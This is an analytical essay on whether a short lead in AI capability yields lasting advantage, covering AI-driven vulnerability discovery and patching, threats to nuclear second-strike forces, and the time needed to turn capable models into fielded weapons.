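Anthropic used its lead for defence. Its Project Glasswing programme gave early access to companies and open-source developers whose software many others depend on. Anthropic said it aimed to give defenders a "durable advantage". According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme had about 50 partners by 22 May, and together they had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities.

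Mozilla's work on Firefox shows how fast repairs can go. Opus 4.6 helped Mozilla fix 22 security flaws in version 148 of the browser. Version 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found, and Mozilla rated 180 of these as highly serious. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

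Most software projects do not have 100 people available to fix flaws. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source code that Anthropic searched, and by 22 May they had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. Some of the delay was because many reports were only weeks old and developers customarily get 90 days. But several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average.

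The share of findings fixed was still low in the autumn. Garrity (2026), writing for the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public record, which listed 202 of 26,153 findings as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two, but either number is below 2 percent. Only about a tenth of the findings had reached maintainers, so the low share does not mean they ignored the rest. People had to check each finding first, and that was the slowest step. Many findings were also less serious than Anthropic's model had estimated. The model rated 91.5 percent of a comparable set as high or critical, and the maintainers agreed on about half.

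Garrity's check also found 18 cases in which someone had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. That is a small number, but it matters for a state with a secret stock of flaws. Anthropic was holding most of its findings only because it was slow to report them, and even that delay was long enough for some to be fixed.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published in June, Anthropic says it plans to shift some of its support from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them and distributing the fixes. Distribution matters because a fix protects only those who install it. It can also increase the danger for everyone else, since attackers can study the fix to learn where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could write exploits for flaws that were publicly known but not yet widely fixed.

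Such a race took place in October over PHP, a language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found in audits with AI, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) had no reports of mass exploitation.

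Attackers therefore had a working exploit within five days of the fix, but defenders still avoided the worst, at least at first. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the fixes and how much to sites restricting access, which required no AI. Mass exploitation is also what a criminal would want, whereas a state that broke into a few valuable servers that week would have tried to hide it.

### What outlasts the lag

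Fixing flaws early is the clearest lasting gain in this episode, because a rival that catches up later cannot use a flaw that is already fixed. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that this benefit will accumulate. Attackers used to have the edge because they could spend months of expert work finding a single flaw, while defenders had to find them all. If AI makes flaws easy to find, that edge shrinks, and defenders can eventually remove the flaws, since a program has only a finite number of them. Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, though they think attackers might do better during the transition.

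A leader that repairs its software early removes the flaws that current models can find, but it will have to repeat the work when better models arrive. Mozilla had already searched Firefox with Opus 4.6 when Mythos Preview found 271 more flaws in it, although Mozilla had also improved its search methods, so the newer model was not the only reason for the additional finds. Programmers also keep adding new code. Mozilla warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, in which case new flaws might appear as fast as anyone removed the old ones.

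A repair to shared software also protects the rival. Chinese users of Firefox got the same 271 fixes as American users. Early repair can therefore make the leader permanently safer without giving it any advantage in an attack. A state that wants to keep a flaw in shared software for an attack has to leave its own citizens exposed to it. This trade-off is weaker for software that only the rival uses, such as its own military programs, but the leader may struggle to get copies to search for flaws.

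For offence, hidden access is the strongest argument that being first could bring a lasting gain. Anthropic imagines a Chinese company reaching the level of Mythos Preview before any American one, and argues that the Chinese government could have used the model to get further into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic is arguing for a policy, but long-lasting intrusions have happened before. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. Even one year of access would last longer than every lag measured in 2026.

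A rival that catches up can use its own AI to search for the intruders. It has an advantage because it has the source code of its own programs, can inspect its own machines, and can disconnect them while it looks. But how well AI can find intruders is much less certain than how well it can attack. Only one of the roughly fifteen benchmarks in Epoch AI's index is explicitly about defence, and a model that is excellent at finding flaws in programs may be mediocre at finding an intruder who has taken care to look like an ordinary user.

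How quickly the rival can secure its network may matter more than how far its AI is behind. Suppose the rival's AI is three months behind, and the leader needs one month to prepare its exploits and three more to get into the network and learn how it works. If the rival can secure the network within two weeks of catching up, the leader has at most three and a half months, which is not enough. If the rival needs two years, the leader has 27 months.

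Two years is plausible for some infrastructure. Goldstein quotes the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who says that operators of power plants and water systems often have not updated them for years, because an update might stop them working with other equipment or set off a chain of failures. A state with an excellent AI model and a complete list of the flaws in its infrastructure could still be unable to take its power stations offline to fix them.

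Measures that don't depend on AI can close the window sooner. After researchers repeatedly used one technique to break out of Firefox's protected area, Mozilla redesigned the browser to block it. Mozilla later found in its logs that the AI models had tried the same technique many times and always failed. Anthropic also recommends older precautions, such as requiring a second form of identification at login, because they help even when a fix arrives late. A slow rival facing a leader with a better model may gain more by redesigning or disconnecting a few vital systems than by trying to find every flaw in them.

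### Networks that matter in a war

The systems a state would most want to disable in a war, above all its rival's nuclear command systems, are among the hardest to reach. Many military networks have no connection to the internet, so a flaw in their software may never have been exposed to an outside attacker. Isolation can fail, as it did when the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that was not connected to the internet. But getting into an isolated network usually depends on people, suppliers or equipment, so an AI that is very good at finding flaws does not by itself provide a way in.

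AISI's tests begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, and they include no human defenders, defensive software or penalty for setting off an alarm. For these reasons, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The later version did complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. It involves industrial equipment, which makes it more relevant to infrastructure, but it has no defenders either.

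In 2026 the leader, Anthropic, reported the flaws it found to the people who could fix them, as quickly as it could check them. A state preparing for war would have kept them secret, and outsiders would not know how many it had or how long they lasted. The repair figures are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a secret stock of flaws would shrink, except for the 18 flaws that others fixed first. The absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is also weak evidence about war, because a state with valuable access to a rival's systems has good reasons not to use it in peacetime.

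Even with access, the attacker has to time a temporary shutdown to coincide with its other operations, and it cannot rehearse on the real network without risking discovery. The rival may also have closed the access a week earlier through a routine update, without ever detecting the intrusion. Commanders therefore cannot verify before a war that the access will work when needed, as they can verify how many missiles they have.

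## Being first to threaten second-strike forces

A state that can destroy or block its rival's nuclear weapons no longer has to fear retaliation, and could make demands that nuclear deterrence now rules out. If any use of AI gives a threshold advantage, using it to gain this ability should, but the threshold is extremely high.

Sam Winter-Levy studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani is a former White House technology official. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026), an interview for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, they describe three ways the leader in AI could undermine a rival's ability to retaliate. The leader could find and destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before the rival launches them, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could shoot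 down whatever the rival launches in reply. Or it could disable nuclear command and control, the people, computers and communications links through which a government orders a launch. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will make any of these reliable enough, though they think very fast AI progress could change that.

### Why the attack has to be nearly perfect

Suppose the rival has ten missile submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so at least one survives about 40 percent of the time. If the chance of destroying each submarine rises to 99 percent, at least one still survives about 10 percent of the time. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

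The problem is worse for weapons that a state has in large numbers, such as missile launchers on trucks.

| Targets | Chance of destroying each | Average number of survivors | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 submarines | 95% | 0.15 | 14% |
| 10 submarines | 95% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 10 submarines | 99% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 200 launchers | 99% | 2 | 87% |
| 200 launchers | 99.9% | 0.2 | 18% |

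These figures assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently, which would not be true if all the weapons shared a weakness. Suppose a new sensor detects something that all ten submarines give off because they share a design, and there is a 95 percent chance that the sensor works as its makers believe. The attacker destroys all ten submarines if it works and none if it doesn't. The chance of complete success rises from 60 to 95 percent. The average number of survivors is still 0.5, but a failure now leaves all ten submarines able to retaliate.

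A breakthrough in AI could well be all-or-nothing in this way, because the same software would probably analyse the data about every submarine. Nuclear states guard against shared weaknesses by keeping several kinds of weapon. The United States has missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers, while Russia and China also have launchers on trucks. Britain relies on submarines alone, so a single advance in detecting them would threaten its whole deterrent.

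How good the odds must be depends on what the attacker hopes to gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for this. If a strike disarms the rival with probability π, retaliation does damage *D*, and the strike itself costs *I*, then striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

If we leave out *I*, then with ten submarines at 95 percent each, the prize must be worth about 67 percent of the damage from retaliation. At 99 percent, it must be worth about 11 percent. Few if any political aims seem worth even a tenth of the damage from a nuclear attack on one's own cities.

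The formula treats retaliation as all or nothing, but specialists disagree about this. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 percent of an arsenal achieves little, since the other 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. US policy has long favoured what its supporters call damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, finds a similar split over how much retaliation a state must be able to threaten. Some experts think a couple of enemy cities is enough, while others want far more. There is therefore no fixed success rate that marks the threshold, and a government already losing a war might accept odds it would never consider in peacetime.

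### Finding and destroying the weapons

Missile silos do not move, and their positions are known, so an attacker mainly needs accuracy. Most of the improvement in accuracy came before modern AI. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and about 90 percent by the time they wrote. If failures are independent, a 90 percent chance per warhead means that an attack on 200 silos would leave an average of two intact with two warheads per silo, and 0.2 with three.

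Better accuracy also lets an attacker use a smaller explosion. The destructive radius grows with the cube root of the yield, so halving the average miss distance lets a warhead with an eighth of the yield destroy the same target. Press calculates that, after two such halvings since 1985, a warhead with about 1/64 of the yield would be as effective against a silo. A strike with small warheads could kill far fewer civilians, which might make a government more willing to order it.

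Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that better sensors were making hidden nuclear weapons vulnerable, just as more accurate missiles had made silos vulnerable, and that the gap between strong and weak nuclear states would widen. They did not claim that survivable forces were impossible. AI strengthens their argument about sensors because it can analyze data that a state collects but its analysts lack the time to study.

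Among second-strike forces, AI seems best suited to targeting truck-mounted launchers. Winter-Levy points out that the United States probably has large stocks of satellite images and intercepted signals, and that China parades its launchers in public, which gives an AI pictures to learn from. The AI would not need to pinpoint each truck, because the attacker could cover a small enough search area with nuclear warheads. But launchers deep inside the rival's territory can hide in tunnels and under bridges, and the attacker needs to know where all of them are at the same moment.

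Second-strike forces would be much easier to destroy in an attack without warning. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* identifies the most feasible case as a surprise strike in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. If the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each submarine, the risk that at least one survives is 40 percent with ten submarines and 14 percent with three. The attacker loses most of this benefit if the rival becomes suspicious and sends out its launchers and submarines.

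Submarines at sea are harder to find than anything on land. Seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation, so radar is nearly useless below the surface and navies mostly listen for submarines. Modern submarines are quieter than much of the background noise. According to Winter-Levy, they are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide.

AI would have to pick fainter sounds out of the noise and combine them with other evidence, such as the magnetic disturbance from a submarine's steel hull or the slight wake it leaves on the surface. Radar satellites can detect some wakes. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) adds that satellite lasers could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, though only in clear weather.

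After finding a submarine, the attacker would also have to keep track of it. A submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 5 kilometres of its last known position after half an hour, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After six hours, the area is more than 11,000 square kilometres. Satellites that pass overhead only occasionally are therefore not enough, and Pimpale expects underwater drones to trail the submarine.

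*Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Bruce Jones, a Brookings Institution researcher, on how physics limits the range, speed and amount of communication with these drones. A drone that follows a submarine perfectly is of little use in a strike lasting minutes if it cannot report the submarine's position in time. The US Navy's very large Orca drone is also about five years late.

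Recent research mostly suggests that submarines will remain hard to detect. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies that people expect to expose submarines and found that only one would improve detection, the use of AI to analyse passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound. Sanchez expects the gains to be gradual and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Quantum sensors can measure tiny magnetic changes, but they also pick up vibration, temperature drift and electromagnetic clutter, according to CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare*. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming seas are shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied.

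Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, however, warn in *Transparent Oceans?* that hiding submarines from future sensors may prove impossible. The US Navy tested AI-powered sonar at a large Pacific exercise in 2026 (Peck 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*), and Britain is putting £90 million into drones, sensors and AI to track Russian submarines (Schuler 2026, *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables*). Better detection would be valuable in an ordinary naval war, where sinking half of the enemy's submarines is a great success, but it would have to improve much further to make a disarming strike safe.

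In a paper for OpenAI, Pruet and colleagues illustrate how forecasts based on past progress could go wrong. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would have in a century at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first deploys, detection science would be fifty years ahead of where planners would have expected it to be at the end of that submarine's service life.

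At that speed, a rival six months behind would lack five years of progress at the old rate. But the example assumes that a century of useful progress remains. If physics allows only modest improvement, faster research will reach the limit sooner without making submarines visible.

A more serious worry is that the other side can update its sensor software at once, while submarines take years to replace. The first Columbia-class submarine takes about eleven years to build, and the class should serve until late in the century, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). A navy that discovers in 2035 that its new submarines are too loud cannot replace them quickly, but it can still change where they go and protect them. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that a state can guard its submarines with the same sensors and drones used to hunt them,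 and Russia and China generally keep theirs near home, where this is easier.

The United States has held an advantage like this before. CSBA's *Is America’s Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?* says American forces trailed Soviet nuclear submarines from the early 1960s to the late 1970s, ready to attack them. At times they followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, according to the Belfer Center. Then the Soviet Union learned from a spy ring led by John Walker how easily the Americans could hear its submarines, and obtained the technology to make them quieter. The American advantage had lasted more than ten years, and it ended without an American strike. To end it, the Soviet Union had to make its submarines quieter, but it did not need sonar as good as the Americans had.

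Tracking the submarines was never enough by itself. Even in 1985, two warheads from the Minuteman III, an American land-based missile, had only a 79 percent chance of destroying a silo, by Press's figures. Such an attack on all 1,398 silos that the Soviet Union had in the early 1980s would have left almost 300 intact. An AI breakthrough in detecting submarines would also not be enough unless the attacker could neutralize the opponent's other nuclear forces.

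### Intercepting what survives

Missile defence lowers the standard a first strike has to meet, because an attacker that can stop ten warheads can leave a few of the rival's weapons intact. The United States has 44 interceptors for stopping such warheads, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit, according to Pimpale. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage 11 warheads, far fewer than one surviving submarine could launch. It would have a 63 percent chance of stopping all 11, assuming independent failures.

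These interceptors hit warheads in space, after the missile has released them among decoys. AI might become better at telling warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data about the decoys. Winter-Levy expects rivals to hide that data, or even to stage missile tests that teach an AI the wrong patterns.

The alternative is to hit the missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases anything. An interceptor in orbit can do this only if it happens to be near the launch site. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) models how many interceptors a state would need. The time available is the missile's burn time minus the time the defender takes to detect the launch, recognise it as a threat and send an interceptor. The interceptor's reach is the time available multiplied by its speed.

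A Chinese silo-based missile may burn for about 190 seconds. If the defender takes 30 seconds to release an interceptor that flies at 4 kilometres per second, the interceptor can travel 640 kilometres before the missile stops burning. Against a missile that burns for only 100 seconds, it can travel 280 kilometres. The area each interceptor covers is proportional to the square of this distance, so the defender needs roughly five times as many interceptors against the faster-burning missile.

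AI could shorten the release time. Cutting it from 30 to 15 seconds would extend the shorter reach to 340 kilometres and reduce the number of interceptors by about a third. But the defender would gain less from this than the rival would gain by shortening its missiles' burn time from 190 to 100 seconds. A 15-second release also leaves no time for a person to decide, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch.

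Stein and colleagues find that stopping four fast-burning North Korean missiles would take more than 5,000 interceptors, even with a 30-second release. Stopping missiles from China's silos would take several thousand in the most optimistic case and tens of thousands in others. About a fifth of the interceptors would fall out of orbit or fail each year. Launching that many is now possible, since the commercial Starlink network has more than 10,000 satellites. But a rival could shoot satellites down, use up the interceptors by launching cheap dummy rockets, or explode a nuclear weapon in orbit. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 study from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, according to which small anti-satellite missiles would have had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors of an earlier design.

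Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a reported range of thousands of miles. A desperate state could also try to smuggle a bomb into the attacker's country before the war.

### Disabling command and control

An attack on command and control could delay the order to launch missiles without destroying any of them. The attacker would then have more time to hunt for submarines and mobile launchers, and would not have to destroy everything at once. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* describes command systems as especially vulnerable to accurate weapons and better sensors.

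AI might help to locate mobile command posts and aircraft, but Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible use, and also the hardest to assess from outside. The problems of isolated networks and untested access are most severe here. If the rival discovers an intrusion, it could look like the start of a nuclear attack, and the attacker can only practise on a model of a network whose details are secret.

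An attacker also faces considerable physical limits. The American nuclear system includes more than 150 separate subsystems, and some states have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Knowing a bunker's exact location does not help an attacker destroy it. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that the weapons themselves use old technology and are not on a network, so an attacker cannot hack them directly. The systems that carry launch orders may be more vulnerable.

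Cutting off those orders may not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built the Dead Hand system to trigger retaliation if its leadership appeared to have been destroyed. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) discusses using such automation to make retaliation more certain when an attack might cripple command and control first. An attacker who relies on cutting off orders therefore has to find out what the rival's forces will do without them, which may be one of the rival's most closely guarded secrets.

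### Whether AI could make a disarming strike affordable

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that AI could still break deterrence because cost, not physics, has kept a disarming strike out of reach. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. A state with a large AI lead could then afford surveillance satellites, underwater drones and missile defences on a scale that no state can afford now.

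Much of the argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for an extra weapon with what the other side pays to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender loses a spending race, but it would win if AI reduced the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million.

Pimpale's figures make a tenfold cut look difficult. At two space-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of spending, and sales and administration for another 21 to 22 percent. If AI eliminated all of these costs, the rest would still be 31 to 51 percent of the original total, a two- or threefold saving. To reach tenfold, AI would also have to cut the remaining costs, which include welding, assembly and purchased parts, by 68 to 80 percent. Pimpale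 answers that many of the parts are expensive because of the engineering behind them. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost over $100,000, but its components may cost only a few thousand. The forecast is therefore possible, but only if suppliers' costs also fall steeply.

The cost-exchange example also leaves out the interceptors that are over the wrong part of the Earth. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, estimates that stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors. At $100,000 each, they would cost more than $160 million, and a second missile launched from the same place at the same time would require roughly as many again. A tenfold fall in price would not reverse the cost-exchange ratio. It would help ground-based interceptors more, because they do not orbit away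 from their targets, but they have to cope with decoys.

Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to build the forces for a disarming strike, and that the United States currently leads China by about seven months. With that lead, a two-year programme could succeed only if China had no simpler countermeasure and took more than 17 months to respond after catching up. A five-year programme would require a delay of more than 53 months. Pimpale expects a leader with better AI to keep answering the rival's countermeasures faster than the rival can invent them. That may be true, but the leader would have to stay well ahead for years. It would therefore depend on a relative gap to build the force, even though the finished force would give it a threshold advantage.

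Winter-Levy and Lalwani make almost the same comparison from the threatened states' side, where the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than those states can adapt. They expect threatened states to adapt in time, because an attacker must be nearly certain of defeating every part of the arsenal, while the defender only has to create doubt. Winter-Levy makes one important exception, for the case where the leader's AI becomes much better at analysing data that the leader already collects. A rival might not see that happen, whereas it would see the leader fill the ocean with sensors or launch thousands of interceptors, and would have years to prepare.

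This exception seems the most dangerous because it needs very little conversion time. A leading state that found its rival's mobile launchers and submarines in existing data could plan a strike with weapons it already had. It would also have a shared weakness to exploit, which would affect the strike's odds of success. But it would have difficulty trusting the result. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's list of the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons when nobody could test it without starting a war.

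The LessWrong essay accepts many of these objections but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It argues that a first strike or missile defence would have little chance of succeeding alone, but that a strike could plausibly destroy most of the weapons and defences could stop the rest. It sees deterrence as mainly providing time, which helps only a state that can use it to improve its own AI and weapons.

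The essay therefore reaches different conclusions about different rivals. The United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could keep strengthening its forces. Russia has a much larger arsenal but can barely compete in AI, so the essay expects it to fall further behind until its position collapses, perhaps without a war. Small nuclear powers are the most vulnerable because their arsenals are smaller and less varied. The judgement about China fits the evidence on timing better than the one about Russia, since Russia could still adopt many of the cheaper countermeasures. The slow decline the essay predicts for Russia would also come from a widening gap, without a single moment when the leader became able to act.

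### Countermeasures that need no equal AI

A state that fears a disarming strike has several options that do not require matching the leader's models. The table lists the main ones and the reasons a government might hesitate to use them.

| Countermeasure | How it hinders the attacker | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave their silos before the attack arrives | A false alarm could start a nuclear war |
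| Sending out more submarines and mobile launchers | Fewer weapons sit at known locations | Expensive, and accidents become more likely |
| Decoys, netting and tunnels | The attacker has to watch or strike more places | Better sensors may eventually see through some of them |
| More warheads and missiles | More weapons survive, and they can swamp defences | A richer attacker may be able to keep pace |
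| Delegated or automatic launch | Killing the leadership no longer prevents retaliation | Accidental or unauthorised launch |
| Anti-satellite weapons | Gaps open in surveillance and missile defence | Using them in a crisis could provoke the attack |

Decoys can be a cheap response. If a state with 200 launchers adds 800 convincing dummies, an attacker that cannot tell them apart has to destroy 1,000 targets. Driving the real launchers faster also helps, because each could be anywhere in a larger area by the time a weapon lands.

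A state that already has early-warning sensors can adopt launch on warning quickly, but a fast enough attack could defeat this policy. Pimpale calculates that a missile fired from a submarine on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes, while leaders would need more than 15 minutes to assess the warning and give the order. A government could close that gap by letting a computer or a local commander decide. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind. A false alarm in September 1983 shows the danger of automating the decision. A Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack, and an officer's doubts helped to prevent a response.

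Building more warheads takes longer but is harder to counter in the short run. Pimpale agrees that a larger arsenal would work at first, because the leader would have to enlarge its own forces before it could again be confident of destroying the rival's. If the leader's costs really had fallen tenfold, the rival would eventually lose this race. But if the rival is only months behind, it may have equally good AI long before then.

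These measures can close the leader's window early, but several of them make accidental war more likely. A rival that believes a disarming strike is coming may adopt them even if the leader is not planning one.

### If both sides reach the threshold

A rival that reaches the leader's level of AI after a disarming strike is too late, at least until it has rebuilt its forces. A lag of a few months would be enough to decide the outcome if the leader had already built the forces it needed for the strike.

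However, the leader may never strike. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to American leaders' belief that the public would not accept such an attack, and to their wish to avoid being the aggressor in another war. A leader in AI could hold back for the same reasons, and also because it doubted that the strike would work. It might instead use the capability as a threat, but the threat would become weaker once the rival had protected its weapons.

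If the rival catches up before any strike and builds similar forces, the leader's advantage disappears, but the old stability may not return. Each side may now be able to disarm the other, and whichever attacks first keeps its weapons. In a crisis, even a government that does not want war may fear that it will lose its whole deterrent if it waits.

The formula for a first strike can show how much this fear matters. It assumes that waiting is safe. Suppose instead that there is a chance *q* that the rival will otherwise strike first and do the same damage *D*. Leaving out the cost of the strike itself, attacking pays if the prize is worth more than

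(1 − π − *q*)*D* / π.

If a side has a 90 percent chance of success and no fear of being attacked (*q* = 0), the prize must be worth at least 11 percent of *D* for attacking to pay. If *q* is 5 percent, the prize needs to be worth only about half as much. If *q* is 10 percent, attacking pays even with no prize. The rival can make the same calculation, and the more each side expects the other to attack, the larger *q* becomes for both.

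Missile defences can add to the danger. A shield that stops 50 warheads is almost useless against a first strike of 1,000, but it could stop all 30 warheads that the victim has left. If both sides have such a shield, it protects whichever side attacks first.

Catching up in AI does not automatically produce this situation, because the rival also has to build the satellites, drones and accurate missiles. The two sides' forces are also not equally exposed. American submarines reach the open ocean directly, while Russian and Chinese ones can shelter near home. The leader may also have used its months ahead to protect its own weapons. However, Press notes that many of the technologies are spreading around the world, though he describes the United States as the leader in many of them. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China is partway through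 arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War.

Both sides could later regain security by making their weapons harder to find, as the Soviet Union did with its submarines. The most dangerous period would be before those countermeasures are ready, when each government knows its own forces are vulnerable and believes the other's are too.

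## From a capable model to a fielded force

After an AI designs a better missile, people still have to test it, build a factory for it, find the materials, train crews to use it and persuade a government to pay. These steps account for most of the time it takes to turn a capable model into a fielded force, and AI can shorten some of them much more than others. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point warns that AI might design a brilliant aircraft very quickly, but production would then have to wait while people refitted assembly lines, bought raw materials and hired skilled workers.

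### Research and testing

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviews the Pentagon's most expensive weapons for Congress each year. According to its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a major programme now takes more than 12 years on average to deliver its first usable capability. That average is probably too low, because several programmes have delayed intermediate steps without changing their delivery dates. The review covers 104 programmes, including the Columbia-class submarine and the delayed Orca drone.

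The Pentagon also has a faster route, which it wants programmes to complete in five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes started on it with immature technology. Nine that started with several immature technologies have since made only limited progress on them. The main example of waste in GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) is an augmented-reality headset for soldiers in close combat, which the Army has yet to deliver.

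AI could write much of a new weapon's software and simulate thousands of designs before anyone builds one. Better simulation may reduce the number of physical tests, but commanders still won't rely on a missile until it has flown, and a failed flight means building another missile.

Much of the delay comes from how the Pentagon acquires weapons and has little to do with intelligence or physics. GAO blames overly prescriptive requirements, among other things, and contrasts the Pentagon with successful companies, which develop products in small steps and spend more only when a product shows progress. Reforming the process could therefore save a government years even without AI, while excellent AI could save very little time if the process stayed the same. The 12-year average also describes the largest and most complicated weapons, so it is a poor guide to how long a cheap drone takes.

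### Factories and materials

The table's construction times for chip plants and data centres come from Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report on economic competition between states with AGI. The others come from Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI on how many robots the world could build if they suddenly became very useful.

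| Project | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Chip plant | 2.5 to 6.5 years |
| Data centre | 1.25 to 5.5 years |
| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more |
| New factory in China | 10 to 12 months, or 6 to 9 at best |
| Converting an existing American car plant | 6 to 10 months |
| Creating the US synthetic rubber industry in the Second World War | 4 years |

If the leader starts building a chip plant on the day its AI crosses a threshold, the plant will open at least 30 months later. By then, a rival with a six-month lag will have been past the same threshold for two years. During the lag, the leader can use only the chips and data centres it already has or is about to finish.

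The state with the best AI may not be the first to field a weapon that AI makes possible. Suppose an American company's AI becomes able to design a much better drone, and a Chinese company's AI can do the same six months later. If both countries need a new factory, the American one opens after 24 months at the earliest, while the Chinese one could open in as little as 12 to 15 months, including the six-month lag. The United States could regain the lead by converting a car plant in 6 to 10 months, but only if the drone can be built in such a plant.

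China has other industrial advantages. Kahl and Mitre point out in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that it installs more industrial robots than any other country and has pioneered factories that run day and night without workers.

A shortage of parts can limit robot production even after the factories are built. The scarcest parts for humanoid robots are high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, even if no other industry uses any. They think that with very strong demand, suppliers could plausibly make 10 to 30 times as many by 2030. That would remove most of the shortage, but far too slowly to help a leader that is only six months ahead.

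Simple weapons that a state can make in large numbers, such as drones, have a much shorter conversion time than submarines or satellites. During the war in Ukraine, production of small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera began in workshops, without any traditional factory, and grew to more than two million a year.

### Training, doctrine and approval

Many of the senior officials Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought adoption would be decisive. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told them that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it. He compared the problem to a feast: if "your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat".

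*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully. Captains had been masters of their own ships, and senior officers saw radio as a threat to that authority. Better radio sets would not have solved this problem. Full integration required the First World War, several acts of Congress and a series of presidential orders.

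Kahl and Mitre see similar obstacles today. American national security agencies lack early access to the newest models, buy things slowly and have a culture that resists change. If an agency receives a model three months after its developer finishes it, half of a six-month lead is already gone.

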